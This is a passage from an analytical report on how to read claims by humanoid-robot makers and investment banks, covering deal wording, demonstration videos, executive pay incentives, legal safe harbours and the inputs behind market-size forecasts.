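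BMW referred questions about the discrepancy to Adcock, and neither he nor Figure answered Del Rey. Later, at a conference, an interviewer asked Adcock whether the arrangement was a pilot or had commercial value. He replied that Figure got "a lot of value" from running robots every day and tracking how they performed, according to *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage*. That is a good reason for a robot maker to run a trial, but it doesn't establish whether the arrangement had commercial value for BMW.

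The project did grow. BMW has since credited the robot with supporting the production of more than 30,000 cars over ten months (Torka, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*), and in June 2026 it announced a new task for Figure's next model. Adcock said the deployment had proved humanoids were "no longer lab experiments", while BMW's production manager called it a pilot.

The number of cars is a poor measure of how much work the robot did. Robotics Press reports a total of more than 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours. That is about three parts per car and, over eleven months, an average of five to six hours per working day, which is less than one full-time worker. Adcock's February statement was therefore misleading about the scale of the work at the time, although the robot later did useful work in a real factory. A forecaster who counted BMW as a customer for one working robot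 would have been close to right.

### 1X's agreement with EQT

In December 2025, 1X, a startup that makes a home robot called NEO, announced a partnership with the Swedish investment firm EQT for up to 10,000 robots between 2026 and 2030. 1X described a "shared intent to facilitate the rollout" across EQT's roughly 300 companies and said each company would decide for itself whether to use any. EQT's venture fund is also an investor in 1X.

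Those terms don't require anyone to buy a robot. EQT negotiated discounts and will coordinate deliveries, but it is not buying the machines, according to Private Equity Wire's *EQT to deploy 10,000 humanoid robots across portfolio companies*, whose headline omits "up to". By the following spring, the condition was also missing from Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026), which reports that EQT "plans to deploy 10,000 of the robots".

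1X could fairly reply that it published the conditions itself. The agreement may also bring in customers, since it gives 300 companies a discount and an introduction. But it is a sales channel, and in the terms used for Northmoor, its 10,000 robots do not count even as a non-binding order, because the companies that might buy them have not signed anything. A forecaster should enter zero firm orders and then estimate how many companies will try the robot.

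A second 1X claim could refer to either a total or an annual rate. When it opened a California factory in April 2026, 1X (2026) announced capacity for 10,000 robots a year, "with plans to reach 100,000+ by the end of 2027". The Los Angeles Times took this to mean 100,000 robots built by then, while KultureGeek's *Le fabricant du Neo veut produire 10 000 robots humanoïdes domestiques* took it to mean a rate of 100,000 a year. A factory that sped up late in 2027 could reach that rate after building far fewer than 100,000 robots. 1X also reported that customers had reserved its entire first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. Meanwhile, the first robots off the line were going to its own laboratory and to internal home tests.

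### Demonstration videos

A video can show a real robot doing a real task and still mislead about how reliably the robot works, how much help it gets, and how many such robots are in use. Figure's BMW video from spring 2025 showed a robot doing the same job that BMW's spokesman had described, while a second robot stood idle beside it. Del Rey asked whether the idle robot was part of the fleet or a prop, and neither company answered.

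A company that films many attempts and shows only the best one can make an unreliable robot look reliable. If a robot folds a shirt successfully in one attempt out of five, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. Cuts can also hide a person resetting the scene, and speeding up the film can hide how slowly the robot moves.

Remote operation matters even more for economic forecasts, because a robot that needs a full-time human operator relocates work without replacing the worker. KultureGeek reports that a person may temporarily take control of 1X's NEO robot for some complex tasks, to help it learn. 1X acknowledges the practice and says it plans and supervises these sessions. This is a reasonable way to collect training data, but it becomes a problem when a clip doesn't make clear which movements were the robot's own, because viewers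 can't tell by watching.

### Targets beside funding rounds

Some of these claims were made around the time a company was trying to raise money. Verdict's *Agility Robotics to merge with Churchill Capital Corp XI in $2.5bn deal* gives the date of Agility's 2025 round.

| Company | Claim | Funding near that date |
|---|---|---|
| Agility | July 2024: hundreds of robots, then thousands the following year | Raising capital at the time; a $400 million round close to completion in April 2025 |
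| Figure | February 2025: a "fleet" at BMW | Reportedly seeking $1.5 billion the same month |
| 1X | December 2025: up to 10,000 robots for EQT's companies | Round of about $100 million in January 2024, led by EQT's venture fund |
| 1X | April 2026: 100,000 or more by the end of 2027 | The same January 2024 round |
| Agility | September 2026: about 800 robots in 2027 and 7,000 by 2030 | SPAC merger agreed in June 2026 and completed in November |

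The match in timing between claims and funding rounds is suggestive at best. A startup that raises money every 18 months and spends six months preparing each round is fundraising a third of the time, so many of its announcements will coincide with a round by chance. 1X made both of its claims about two years after the round in the table. The SPAC study is stronger evidence because it compares what firms published before and after the deal.

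Agility's latest figures resemble the projections in that study. Going from 800 robots to 7,000 in three years means slightly more than doubling every year. Reaching 800 in 2027 also looks difficult. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), from a minor site that draws on Agility's filings, reports that the company has built about ten of the new model and will not release it generally until the end of 2027, so most of the 800 would have to go to early customers.

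Agility also advertises more than $300 million of "committed" orders. GeekWire found in the fine print that they come from one customer, cover 1,000 robots over three years, and depend on Agility reaching certain milestones. Nexithon Technologies adds that the customer is a related party. Agility discloses these conditions and warns that deployment dates, prices and use could differ from its assumptions.

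### Who discounts the pitch

Founders can reply that exaggeration fools nobody, because professional investors expect it and correct for it. The venture capitalist Guy Kawasaki says he adds a year to a startup's delivery date and multiplies its projection by 0.1.

Some evidence supports this defence. Collewaert, Vanacker and Anseel, whose work UNSW BusinessThink describes, studied startups that already had investors and reported to them every year. Forecasts exceeded the next year's revenue by about 22 percent on average. Investors rated the over-optimistic firms as riskier, and inflated forecasts did not help firms secure another round. The protections that Gornall and Strebulaev found in share contracts also suggest that investors prepare for disappointment.

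But investors who expect exaggeration may still correct for it inaccurately. Kawasaki's rule would cut a typical forecast in that study far too much, and the researchers recommend a discount of about 20 percent. That discount is for revenue forecasts one year ahead at firms that investors already monitor, so it would be much too small for a five-year target from a startup with almost no sales. Investors also make predictable mistakes in choosing companies. In *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, Lyonnet and Stern (2025) used French administrative data to build a model of startup success. They found that venture capitalists backed some firms that the model predicted would do badly and passed over others that it predicted would do well. According to NBER's *Exploring the Intricacies of Venture Capital Valuations*, Gornall and Strebulaev write that even "sophisticated insiders"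 grossly misunderstand the share structures behind valuations.

When investors privately discount founders' forecasts, they could make the public numbers worse, even if the discount is accurate. If investors divide every forecast by ten, a founder who expects to sell 1,000 robots has to claim 10,000 for them to arrive at the right number. A journalist or an AI forecaster who reads the same pitch without applying the discount will get a number ten times too high.

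Evidence from SPACs suggests that ordinary investors take projections more literally than institutions do. *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) reports that unusual trading by private individuals increased with the revenue growth a company forecast, while unusual trading by institutions did not. Share prices also rose more after more aggressive forecasts, so any scepticism among institutions did not cancel the effect.

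Agility's merger is a mixed signal. Holders of the SPAC's shares could take their money back before the deal closed, and about $164 million of an expected $420 million remained (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*). But such withdrawals are common even in deals that investors like, and Agility's shares opened above the merger price.

Outside readers have less information than investors, who can ask to see contracts and test results before they pay. Even a careful reader who relied only on 2026 press coverage of the EQT agreement could have been misled, because the coverage described a plan to deploy 10,000 robots and gave no sign that the claim needed discounting.

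### Signs to look for in a startup's claim

- **Words that remove the commitment.** "Up to", "available", "intent" and "capacity" each allow the true number to be zero. GXO, a logistics company that uses Agility's robots, has signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 from another maker, Apptronik, as Nexithon Technologies reports. It should count as interest until GXO signs a purchase contract.
- **A buyer with a stake in the seller.** Check the list of investors before treating an order as independent demand.
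- **An impressive total with no rate.** Agility's robots have moved more than 100,000 containers at a GXO warehouse since 2024. Spread over 500 working days, that would be 200 a day for the whole site, though the total may be out of date. Ask how many robots did the work, over how many hours, and how often a person stepped in.
- **A customer who describes the work more modestly.** The customer usually has less to gain from exaggerating. GXO's chief executive has said that its humanoids do not yet earn a return and that he expects one in a couple of years.
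- **A target that falls due after the next round.** Look up what the company promised for this year before reading what it promises for 2030.
- **A video without conditions.** A useful demonstration comes with the number of attempts, the playback speed and a plain statement of whether anyone controlled the robot. A live demonstration in front of people who can change the task is better still.
- **An admission that hurts the pitch.** Agility's disclosure of $1.8 million in sales deserves more weight than its forecast of 7,000 robots, because the company had every reason to wish the sales figure were higher.

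## Reading claims by listed robot makers

Investors reprice a listed company every trading day, whereas a startup gets a new price only when it raises money. The listed company's managers usually own shares, pay staff partly in shares and can sell new shares to fund factories, so they gain as soon as investors expect more robots, even if the company has not built them.

Tesla shows how high a company's market value can be relative to its profits. When its board approved a new pay award for Elon Musk in September 2025, the company was worth $1,078 billion, about 183 times its net income over the previous year, according to figures in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025), a presentation to shareholders. In October 2026, before Tesla had put its Optimus humanoid on sale, Musk repeated that Optimus and the Cybercab, a driverless taxi, would make up the vast majority of the company's value, as TuttoTech's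 *Tesla avvia la produzione di Optimus a Fremont* (2026) reports.

### Why announcements pay early

Suppose a carmaker's existing business is worth $20 billion, and investors see a 10 percent chance that it will also build a robot business worth $500 billion. That chance adds 0.10 × $500 billion, or $50 billion, to the company's value. An announcement that raises the chance to 12 percent adds another $10 billion, half the value of the car business, before the company has made any robots.

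Managers may inflate such announcements even when investors see through them, for a reason explained in Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989). In Stein's model, a manager can raise this year's earnings at the expense of larger earnings later, for example by skipping a worthwhile investment. Investors cannot see the manager do this, but they understand the temptation and subtract the inflation they expect. A manager who resists is worse off, because investors subtract it anyway.

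The same logic applies to production targets. Suppose a manager expects to make 6,000 robots and gains $100 through the share price for each robot investors expect. Padding the target also has a cost, because a bigger miss brings more embarrassment and legal risk. Suppose each additional padded robot costs the manager 2.5 cents times the number already added. The manager pads until the next robot would cost $100, which happens at 100 ÷ 0.025 = 4,000, and announces a target of 10,000. Investors subtract 4,000 and correctly infer that the manager expects 6,000. If the manager had announced 6,000, they would have expected only 2,000.

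The padding fools nobody, but it still costs the manager $200,000. If the manager is about to sell shares, and each robot investors believe in is worth $200 to the manager, the padding would double to 8,000 robots. It would also double if embarrassment and legal risk together cost half as much per padded robot.

The investors in Stein's model know the manager's incentives exactly, but real investors have to guess them. A reader who subtracts 4,000 from an unusually candid company's target will be as wrong as one who accepts the target of a company that exaggerates freely.

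In some cases, markets have not made the correction at all. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) studied companies that took internet-sounding names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares beat the market by about 74 percent over the ten days around the announcement, and the gain did not fade in the period studied. A new name can signal a real change of strategy, but that cannot explain why companies with little internet business gained about as much as the others.

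That study covers a bubble, so its 74 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of what the word "humanoid" adds to a share price today. But it does show that managers can sometimes profit from a label alone, and in a market where that happens, investors may not have already discounted exaggerated claims.

### Tesla's 2025 pay award

A pay contract shows which results a manager is rewarded for, and Musk's is public. The agreement attached to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) grants him up to 423,743,904 shares, about 12 percent of the company, in 12 equal tranches. Each tranche requires Tesla to reach a higher market value and meet more of 12 operational goals. The first requires $2 trillion and any one goal, the second $2.5 trillion and any two, and so on up to $8.5 trillion and all 12.

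One of the goals is to deliver a million "bots". Three others concern cars, subscriptions to driving software and robotaxis, and the remaining eight concern profit. Musk could meet 11 goals and earn 11 tranches without delivering any robots. Tesla could meet the car goal, 20 million vehicles since the company began, without increasing its annual deliveries. It had built 8 million by June 2025 and delivered 1.79 million in 2024. At that rate it would reach 20 million around early 2032, with more than three years of the ten-year award left. If Tesla delivered a million robots while its value stayed below $2 trillion, Musk would earn nothing from the award.

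The agreement defines a bot as "any robot or other physical product with mobility using artificial intelligence" that is made by or for Tesla and isn't a vehicle. Optimus counts, but the definition doesn't require legs, arms, a minimum price or useful work. A small wheeled machine that carried drinks around a house would apparently qualify, so a million bots delivered under the agreement might not all be humanoids.

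The definition of "delivered" is stricter. A bot counts only when control of it first passes to a third party, or when it meets a similar test that Tesla uses in its accounts. Robots that Tesla builds and keeps in its own factories would normally not count. A sale to another of Musk's companies might count, because the agreement treats only Tesla and its subsidiaries as the company.

Two clauses let Musk earn tranches on market value without meeting the operational goals. The first applies from September 2028 if an event outside Tesla's control, such as a restrictive law or a war, has substantially hurt the company's ability to meet the robot, robotaxi or software goal. The second applies if control of Tesla changes hands. Tesla was in merger talks with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in late 2026, and whether a merger would trigger the second clause would depend on how the deal was structured.

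| Part of the award | What satisfies it | Robots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Market-value step | Average value above the step over both six months and 30 days | None |
| Robot goal | A million bots passed to third parties | One million |
| The 11 other goals | Cars, software, robotaxis and profit | None directly |
| Outside-event clause | Market value, including a one-year average | None |
| Change of control | The price at the time of the deal | None |

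Most of the award therefore rewards a higher share price, but a brief rise won't earn it because the value must hold for six months. Even then, Musk receives the shares outright only seven and a half or ten years after the grant. *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025), a note from the pay consultancy Meridian, explains that he must also give up $334.09 per share, the price on the grant date. The award is worthless if the shares end up below that price.

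At the share count in Meridian's example, a market value of $2 trillion means a share price of about $619. One tranche would then be worth 35.3 million × ($619 − $334), or about $10 billion. If the price then fell back to $368, roughly where it stood in October 2026, the same tranche would be worth $1.2 billion. Musk would keep the tranche, because a step counts permanently once it is reached, but he would lose most of its value, so he gains from a story about robots only if investors keep believing it for years.

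If the million-robot goal were the last unmet condition and Tesla were worth $8.5 trillion, the final tranche would bring Musk about $81 billion, or $81,000 per robot. That is about four times the $20,000 price often reported in the press, which Tesla has never confirmed. Musk would then have good reason to have Tesla put out cheap robots that met the definition, even at a loss.

Tesla's board argued that the award pays only if shareholders win. Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, which advise shareholders on how to vote, recommended rejecting the award, but more than 75 percent of the votes cast were in favour. The board is right that Musk and long-term shareholders gain together. But their interests differ from those of someone trying to count robots, because they benefit from a high share price whether it comes from robots, cars or investor optimism.

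### What Tesla said in October 2026

Share prices do not always push managers towards larger numbers. Tesla did not offer one with its third-quarter results in 2026, although profit had fallen 43 percent from a year earlier, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). In the third quarter of 2025, profit had fallen 37 percent, while Musk talked of robots ending poverty and performing surgery, as The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla's self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty* reported. Third-quarter profit in 2026 was therefore little more than a third of its 2024 level.

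Tesla announced that it had begun making its first "production-quality" robots on high-volume lines in Fremont, California, but it did not say how many it had made. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, notes that the update also left the capacity field for Optimus blank and disclosed no orders or sales. Musk expected deliveries to outside companies around the end of 2027 and told investors not to expect large sales that year. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, lists the robot's hands, durability and AI as the obstacles.

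Musk had been similarly cautious in July. According to a transcript from AllMind, he said he wanted to "calibrate people correctly" and warned that the first part of the production ramp would be "quite flat and long". In late October a robotics investor reported that consumers might soon be able to reserve an Optimus. Musk replied "No" to a question about ordering one in December, according to Motor1's *Tesla Could Soon Start Taking Orders For Its Humanoid Robot*. He could have left the rumour uncorrected if he had wanted only to excite shareholders.

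His caution may have come from experience. Tesla had missed its 2025 target for Optimus by a factor of at least six, and another miss within months would have been easy to spot. Longer-term claims remained as large as ever. The Fremont line is designed to make a million robots a year, and Tesla's long-term aim for a second factory in Texas is ten million. In the terms of Stein's model, the penalty for padding had risen for 2026 and 2027 forecasts but was still small for 2035.

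Journalists also made the October forecast sound firmer than it was. Musk said it would probably take at least a year, and perhaps somewhat longer, to reach 20,000 robots a week, according to the wire report in cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) and TuttoTech both changed this estimate of the minimum time into an aim to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027.

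Musk himself sounded more definite by 3 December. At Tesla's annual meeting, he said he expected a useful Optimus to be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). "At scale" could mean far fewer than 20,000 a week, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict. The October statement is more useful to a forecaster because it included a rate and a warning that it might slip.

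Tesla will mostly keep its first robots. It plans an "Optimus Academy" in which 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks and generate training data, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla could therefore report producing 20,000 robots in 2027 while shipping almost none and putting none to productive work. At the production rate it eventually hopes to reach, Tesla would build enough robots for the academy in about a week.

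Tesla's shares fell almost 5 percent in early trading after the results. Investors were also reacting to lower profits and rising expenses, so the fall is poor evidence that candour about robots hurt the share price.

### Unitree's listing

Unitree went public in 2026. Its shares rose on their first day but have since fallen by more than half from their peak. Meanwhile, revenue was up 56 percent in the first nine months of the year. If a share price halves while revenue grows by that much, investors pay about a third as much for each yuan of sales (0.5 ÷ 1.56). Most of the movement in such a price comes from changing expectations, so a forecaster who treated the peak as evidence about future robot numbers would have had to abandon the forecast within months, even though the company was still producing robots.

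A company's prospectus is more useful than its share price, because a company going public has to describe its customers. Unitree's prospectus showed that research and education was the largest market for its humanoids. This agrees with IDC's finding that factories took few of the robots shipped in 2025. The disclosure also deserves extra weight because it hurts Unitree's pitch to investors.

Other Chinese makers may find it harder to list. Reuters relayed a report, which it could not verify, that China was tightening the listing conditions for humanoid companies. If the report is correct, the change could either discourage or encourage inflated claims. Companies with no prospect of listing would have less reason to impress the public, while those near the threshold would have more reason to show sales quickly, including sales to affiliated buyers.

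### UBTECH's orders and share sales

Stein's model predicts more padding just before a company sells shares. UBTECH, which is listed in Hong Kong, allows a rough test because it announces large orders one at a time and has repeatedly sold new shares. In July 2025 it announced an order worth about 90 million yuan and, within days, a sale of new shares for roughly HK$2.5 billion. In late November it announced a 264 million yuan contract and, within days, a share sale of about HK$3.1 billion. Each sale raised more than ten times the value of the order announced just before it.

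One such match could easily happen by chance, but two are less likely to. If a company announces one large order a month, a share sale on a random date has about a 13 percent chance of falling within four days after an order, and two such sales have about a 2 percent chance of both doing so. But someone went looking for this pattern, so finding it is less surprising than if it had a 2 percent chance.

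UBTECH may also have had innocent reasons to announce orders before selling shares. A company that knows about a large unpublished order should publish it before selling, so that investors don't trade without important information. Companies also prefer to sell after their share price has risen, and real orders raise prices. The dates therefore show that UBTECH benefited from announcing orders when it did, but not that the orders were exaggerated.

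Deliveries are a better test than orders. By Counterpoint's count, UBTECH shipped about 4,100 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, so it is clearly building robots as well as announcing orders. To check a particular contract, a reader can look for the buyer's name, the delivery date and the revenue in the next annual report. If a contract is announced in November with deliveries "over the coming year", revenue from it should appear in the following year's accounts.

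### What restrains a listed company

Listed makers face closer legal scrutiny than most startups. Auditors check their accounts, and they can normally record revenue from a robot only after handing it to a customer. Investors can sue over a false prospectus, and in the United States they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Managers of both listed and private companies can also face fraud suits or prosecution if they knowingly mislead investors.

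Prosecutors have charged at least one founder over claims about unfinished machines. In 2022 an American jury convicted Trevor Milton, founder of the truck maker Nikola, of fraud over claims about the company's technology. One Nikola video appeared to show a truck driving, but the truck was rolling down a slope. President Trump pardoned Milton in 2025. Prosecutors had a case because many of Milton's claims were about what Nikola already had.

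Claims about the future carry much less legal risk for the company. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" that protects listed American companies from private suits over forward-looking statements. The protection applies if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and attaches meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without adequate warnings, investors lose unless they can prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

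This is why earnings calls open with a standard disclaimer. According to an AlphaStreet transcript, Tesla's head of investor relations told listeners in October 2025 that the company would make forward-looking statements, that results "could differ materially", and that its filings described the risks. Much of what Musk then said about future robots had legal protection.

Tesla has already benefited from this protection after missing a production target. In 2017 it aimed to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, and it fell far short. Shareholders sued, alleging that managers knew the goal was out of reach. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, largely because the target and the assurances about meeting it were forward-looking. Tesla reached 5,000 a week in mid-2018, about six months late.

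The safe harbour doesn't cover statements of present fact, audited financial statements or a company's first sale of shares to the public, and it doesn't stop the government from bringing a case. It also doesn't cover UBTECH, which is listed in Hong Kong, or Unitree, which is listed in mainland China. Still, there is a good argument for having it, since companies that feared a lawsuit over every missed plan would publish fewer plans, and investors would know less.

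For a company like Tesla, it makes a false count of existing robots legally dangerous and an enormous target for 2030 fairly safe. A reader should expect such companies to be precise about the past, if they disclose it at all, and optimistic about the future. Tesla's October update fits this pattern. It gave no number for robots built and set a goal of a million a year, although a company can have other reasons for withholding a small number during a factory's first weeks.

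Even official documents differ in legal status. Tesla (2025) attached its quarterly update to a form stating that the update was "furnished" and not "filed" under one section of American securities law. That section gives investors an extra way to sue over false statements in filed documents. Ordinary fraud rules still cover the update, so the difference is modest, but it is a reason to prefer the audited annual report, which is filed.

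### Which document to trust for what

The same company may give several versions of one number, so it helps to know what each document can support.

| Document | Good evidence for | Weak evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Audited annual accounts | Revenue, losses, cash and unsold stock | Number of robots, unless the company reports it separately |
| Prospectus | Past sales, types of customer, ties between buyer and seller, known risks | Demand several years ahead |
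| Quarterly update | Whether a line is under construction or running | Output, if the company gives only capacity |
| Earnings call | Delays, technical problems and plans for the next few months | Targets more than a year or two away |
| Order announcement | The existence and value of a contract | Deliveries, repeat purchases or useful work |
| Executive pay agreement | What the manager gains from, and how the company defines its goals | What the board expects to happen |
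| Share price | What investors will pay today | How many robots anyone will build |

The fields a company leaves blank are also informative. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, Tesla listed capacity for most of its car and battery lines but only "construction" for Optimus, and warned that installed capacity is not the current production rate. By October the Fremont line was listed as in early ramp, but its capacity field was still blank. For that quarter, a forecaster should record that production had started, treat the figure of a million robots a year as a design goal, and enter zero for outside deliveries.

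## Reading bank and market-research forecasts

Tesla gives no figure for its own robot capacity, yet banks publish forecasts for the whole industry decades ahead. Investors call these forecasts sell-side research because their analysts work for banks and brokers that sell shares and trading services. Forecasters disagree widely. For 2035, *Humanoid Robot*, a Goldman Sachs report (Du and Isayama, 2024), puts the market at $38 billion. Barclays expects $200 billion, and the consultancy Roland Berger expects $300 billion in its baseline case. Interact Analysis projected about $15 billion, a twentieth of Roland Berger's baseline.

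### How analysts build a market figure

Most long-range figures come from multiplying a few inputs:

market size = workers × share of their work a robot could do × adoption rate × yearly revenue per robot

The adoption rate is the fraction of that work that employers hand over to robots. The formula also assumes that one robot does the work of one person.

If a country has 100 million workers, robots could do 20 percent of their work, employers hand over 10 percent of that, and each robot brings in $10,000 a year, the forecast is 2 million robots and a market of $20 billion a year. Raising every input by half, to 150 million workers, 30 percent, 15 percent and $15,000, gives 6.75 million robots and a market of just over $101 billion, about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06). None of the new inputs looks absurd by itself. Even raising each original input by 10 percent, which an analyst could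 easily defend, adds 46 percent to the market.

Errors can also cancel. If each of the four inputs is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the total is exactly right in 6 of the 16 possible combinations. It is too high by a factor of at least 2.25 in 5 of them and too low by at least that factor in the other 5. An incentive to publish a large number pushes all four inputs upward, which makes the errors less likely to cancel.

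Du and Isayama used a simple version of this method to test their forecast of 1.4 million shipments in 2035. They took the workforces in carmaking and four kinds of dangerous work, and assumed that robots would replace 5, 10 or 15 percent of the workers. This gives demand for about 1.1, 2.3 or 3.4 million robots. The percentages are assumptions, so the test doesn't show that employers will replace that many workers.

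Coal mining accounts for 45 percent of the total. At a 10 percent replacement rate, the table lists about a million robots for coal mines, which implies more than 10 million coal miners. Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks mines, estimated in 2023 that operating mines employed about 2.7 million. Definitions of a coal worker vary, but using the smaller number would cut total demand by a third. The analysts' separate estimate of a robot's payback time assumes that it works twice as efficiently as a person, which would halve the number of robots needed to replace the same workers.

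The weakest input to Citi's robot forecasts is the substitution rate, or how much human work each robot replaces. Rob Garlick, who worked on the forecasts, estimated that some humanoids could pay for themselves in as little as 36 weeks, but said it was "not clear" what substitution rate to use, according to a Yahoo Finance article reposted by Climateer Investing (2024). If a robot with a 36-week payback did only a quarter of the assumed work, it would take 144 weeks to pay for itself, before counting repairs and electricity.

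### The input that carries Morgan Stanley's total

In *Could AI Robots Help Fill the Labor Gap?* (2024), Morgan Stanley used a model of the American labour market to forecast 8 million humanoids by 2040, affecting $357 billion of wages, and 63 million by 2050, affecting roughly $3 trillion. That is about $45,000 of wages per robot in 2040 and $48,000 in 2050, so almost all the growth in affected wages comes from the number of robots.

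That number depends heavily on when adoption accelerates. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) reproduces the bank's projected path, which starts with 40,000 American humanoids in 2030 and adds more than half of the 2050 total after 2044. The table shows the effect of delaying the whole path.

| Delay | American humanoids in 2050 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
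| None | 62.7 million | – |
| 2 years | 51.6 million | 18% |
| 4 years | 38.5 million | 39% |
| 10 years | 8.4 million | 87% |

The start date assumed in a forecast model could well be wrong by ten years. Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues (2026), in *Race to Infinite Labor*, a report for the broker William Blair, write that only a few years ago many people expected mass commercialisation to take 15 to 20 years. By mid-2026 the consensus for large-scale use in warehouses and factories was three to five years. Informed opinion that has shifted by more than a decade can shift back. A reader who can check only one input should check the start date.

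### What the dollars measure

Two market figures can differ because they cover different things. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) puts the world market at $5 trillion by 2050, with about a billion humanoids in use. One passage of the report includes supply chains, repair and maintenance in the $5 trillion, while another adds them on top.

The size of the market also depends on how long robots last. Once the number in use stops growing, makers sell only replacements, so yearly revenue equals the number in use divided by a robot's lifetime in years, times the price. If a billion robots each last five years and cost $25,000, makers sell 200 million a year for $5 trillion. If the robots last ten years, revenue halves, even though the same number are in use. Morgan Stanley expects a 2050 price of about $50,000 in rich countries and as little as $15,000 in poorer ones. Yearly revenue of $5 trillion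 would mean sales of 100 million robots at the higher price or 333 million at the lower one.

By May 2026, Morgan Stanley had raised its market forecast from $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). The bank still expected a billion robots worldwide and 302.3 million in China. The increase therefore reflects a change in price, lifetime or scope, and is not a reason to expect more robots.

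Forecasts based on wages are even larger. In the Morgan Stanley podcast *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy* (2025), the analyst Adam Jonas multiplied 4 billion workers by $10,000 each to get $40 trillion, eight times the bank's forecast of the market for the robots themselves. He called this a more accurate way to think about the robots' economic potential. The total may be a useful upper limit on what employers could save, but it assumes that robots replace every worker, and robot makers would not collect all the savings.

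Sparenblek and colleagues also start from wages. They put the American opportunity at $3.8 trillion to $5.4 trillion, the total pay in logistics, manufacturing, construction, retail and hospitality, and healthcare. The report ranks occupations by how easily a humanoid could do them, but the total appears to cover whole sectors. Its 12.8 million manufacturing workers are roughly everyone American manufacturers employ, including managers and office staff. As a cross-check, the analysts assume that makers will one day build as many humanoids as the world now builds vehicles, 96.4 million a year, at $20,000 each. That gives nearly $2 trillion, but it assumes how many robots people will buy, which is the most important question.

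Totals for all robots cause further confusion when they are read as humanoid forecasts. Citi's *The Rise of AI Robots* (2024) forecasts 1.3 billion "AI-robots" by 2035, but that total includes machines for cleaning, driving and delivery. Citi forecasts almost 650 million humanoids by 2050. FNArena (2025) describes a Morgan Stanley model that reaches $25 trillion but covers driverless vehicles and drones as well as humanoids.

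### What analysts and their employers gain

Banks usually give research to investment funds, which pay for it partly through the commissions on their trades. A favourable report tends to bring more trades than an unfavourable one, because any client can buy a share but only those who own or borrow it can sell it. A large market forecast also covers many companies at once. Alongside its forecasts, Morgan Stanley published the "Humanoid 100", a list of companies that could benefit from humanoids, and Jonas's colleague Sheng Zhong told listeners that it was "not too early to invest". Goldman Sachs suggested that component makers might offer the best opportunities for now.

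Banks also earn fees for underwriting, which means arranging a company's sale of shares and often promising to buy any that investors don't want. At an illustrative fee of 2 percent, UBTECH's sale of about HK$3.1 billion of shares in late 2025 would have earned its banks about HK$62 million. A company is unlikely to choose a bank whose analysts have recently told investors that its market will never develop.

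Analysts also need access to the companies they cover. Managers decide who gets a factory tour or a private meeting, and an analyst who offends them may lose both. Goldman discloses that companies sometimes pay for site visits by its Australian analysts. Du and Isayama based their view that mass production would make an expensive type of screw cheaper on conversations with potential suppliers. They relied on UBTECH for information on how much Chinese manufacturing work people still do by hand. Those companies know the subject well, but they benefit if investors expect many robots.

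Finally, a higher sales forecast can directly raise the price an analyst puts on a share. Citi Research (2025) valued UBTECH at about 21 times its expected sales for the coming year, close to the average for companies in the humanoid supply chain. At that multiple, every extra HK$100 million of forecast sales adds about HK$2.1 billion to the company's estimated value. Because the multiple is based on the share prices of other humanoid companies, the analyst will overprice UBTECH if investors have overpriced the whole group.

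### What studies of analysts found

Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols published one of the main tests of underwriting pressure in 1998. They studied American companies that sold new shares between 1989 and 1994, and compared analysts at the banks that handled each sale with analysts at other firms. The underwriters' analysts forecast higher long-term growth and made more favourable recommendations, but their earnings forecasts for the next year or two were generally no higher.

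In 2000 Patricia Dechow, Amy Hutton and Richard Sloan reported a similar pattern for share sales between 1981 and 1990. Analysts were too optimistic about long-term growth around a sale, and those working for the lead underwriter were the most optimistic. Their forecasts were also higher when the company paid the bank larger fees. The link to fees makes conflict of interest a more likely explanation, though a bank may also win more business from companies its analysts sincerely admire.

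Analysts face career pressure to be optimistic even without an underwriting deal. Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik (2003) followed roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were often more optimistic than their peers were about 90 percent more likely to move up and 38 percent less likely to move down. Job moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism when analysts covered companies their employers had underwritten.

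These studies concern forecasts for individual companies, and nobody has run the same test on humanoid forecasts. They do suggest that bias is easiest to indulge in long-range figures. Analysts are soon embarrassed by a wrong forecast of next year's earnings, but they will probably have retired before a 2050 forecast can be checked. A bank can therefore publish an extravagant forecast for mid-century even when its forecast for this year is cautious. Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting only 14,000 shipments in China, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026), while still predicting a billion robots by 2050.

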